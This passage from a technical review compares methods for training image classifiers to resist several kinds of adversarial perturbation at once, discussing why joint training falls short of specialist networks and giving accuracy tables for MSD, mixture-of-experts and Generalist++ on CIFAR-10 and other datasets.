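| All 21 attacks in every update | 51.46% | 47,241 seconds |
| CAS | 51.79% | 2,408 seconds |

Nearly all of the gain comes from including the attacks in training. How the method selects them makes little difference. Running all 21 every time also adds little, and it takes about 20 times as long. An attacker who could choose among the 21 types for each image would succeed much more often than these averages indicate.

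In another experiment, they added the 18 non-norm attacks to training in groups of three. Accuracy against glitch, kaleidoscope and blur attacks clearly improved when that group was added. Accuracy against another group, which included whirlpool and polka-dot patterns, fell slightly when edge, fog and texture attacks were added, and rose only when the group itself was added. For these groups, training on other attacks was a poor substitute for training on the attacks themselves. Robustness in the three norms declined slightly but steadily as they added more attacks.

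### Why joint training falls short

A jointly trained network might fall short of the specialists because robustness in one norm conflicts with robustness in another on the given data, because the network or training set is too small, or because the training attacks are too weak. On MNIST, weak training attacks explain at least part of the shortfall, since gradient-free attacks found adversarial examples that the training attacks had missed. MSD also lost accuracy when it used fewer steps, which suggests that the strength of the training attack matters.

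The cause is less clear on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so they had enough capacity to fit those images and fell short only on new ones. More training images might help, but Tramèr and Boneh also suspect that the networks memorised images because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. The 100% figure fits this explanation equally well, and the data would then contain a conflict like the one in their two-norm theorem.

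When Zhang and Wang raised the number of layers with separate experts from three to five, union accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 18.23% to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.65% to 42.93% on ImageNet-100. With seven layers, it was slightly lower than with five on both datasets. Extra capacity thus helped up to a point, though an attack that steers the router might remove some of the gain. Larger networks usually do better against single attacks too, so higher union accuracy doesn't prove that the gap to the ceiling has narrowed.

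Tramèr and Boneh describe one case in which the data can't explain why a single network trained against two attacks loses accuracy. Rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at the edges. A program could check for these and send the image to the rotation specialist if it finds any, or to the ℓ∞ specialist if it doesn't. Its accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, would be about 76.8%, but average training reached only 73.0%. Because the program uses two networks, limited capacity could still explain part of the difference.

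*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence that the training procedure matters. The researchers train two identical networks, one on ℓ∞ attacks and the other on ℓ2 attacks, and keep a running average of their weights. Late in training, they periodically copy the average back into both networks. The final classifier is the averaged network, which is no larger than either of the two. The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

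| Training | Clean | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% |
| Average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 losses | 85.61% | 39.48% | 61.34% |
| MSD | 82.91% | 46.08% | 58.97% |
| *Generalist++* | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% |

The data and the network size are the same in every row, but ℓ∞ accuracy varies by almost seven points among the three joint methods. Averaging the losses lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by about five points compared with ℓ∞ training alone, while the other two don't lower it. That comparison makes them look somewhat better than they are, because the ℓ∞-only baseline is weak. Another ResNet-18, trained on ten-step PGD examples, reached 48.33% in the tests of the quadratic upper bound. The paper's "union" score of 55.67% is the mean of the two attack accuracies, but true union accuracy can't exceed 46.24%.

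The experiment also covers an easy pair of norms, since ℓ∞-trained networks usually keep much of their robustness in ℓ2. For the harder pair, ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the shortfall depends on how good the specialists are. If a better method raised the ℓ1 specialist on CIFAR-10 from 66.2% to 70%, the same jointly trained network would be nine points below the ceiling instead of five.
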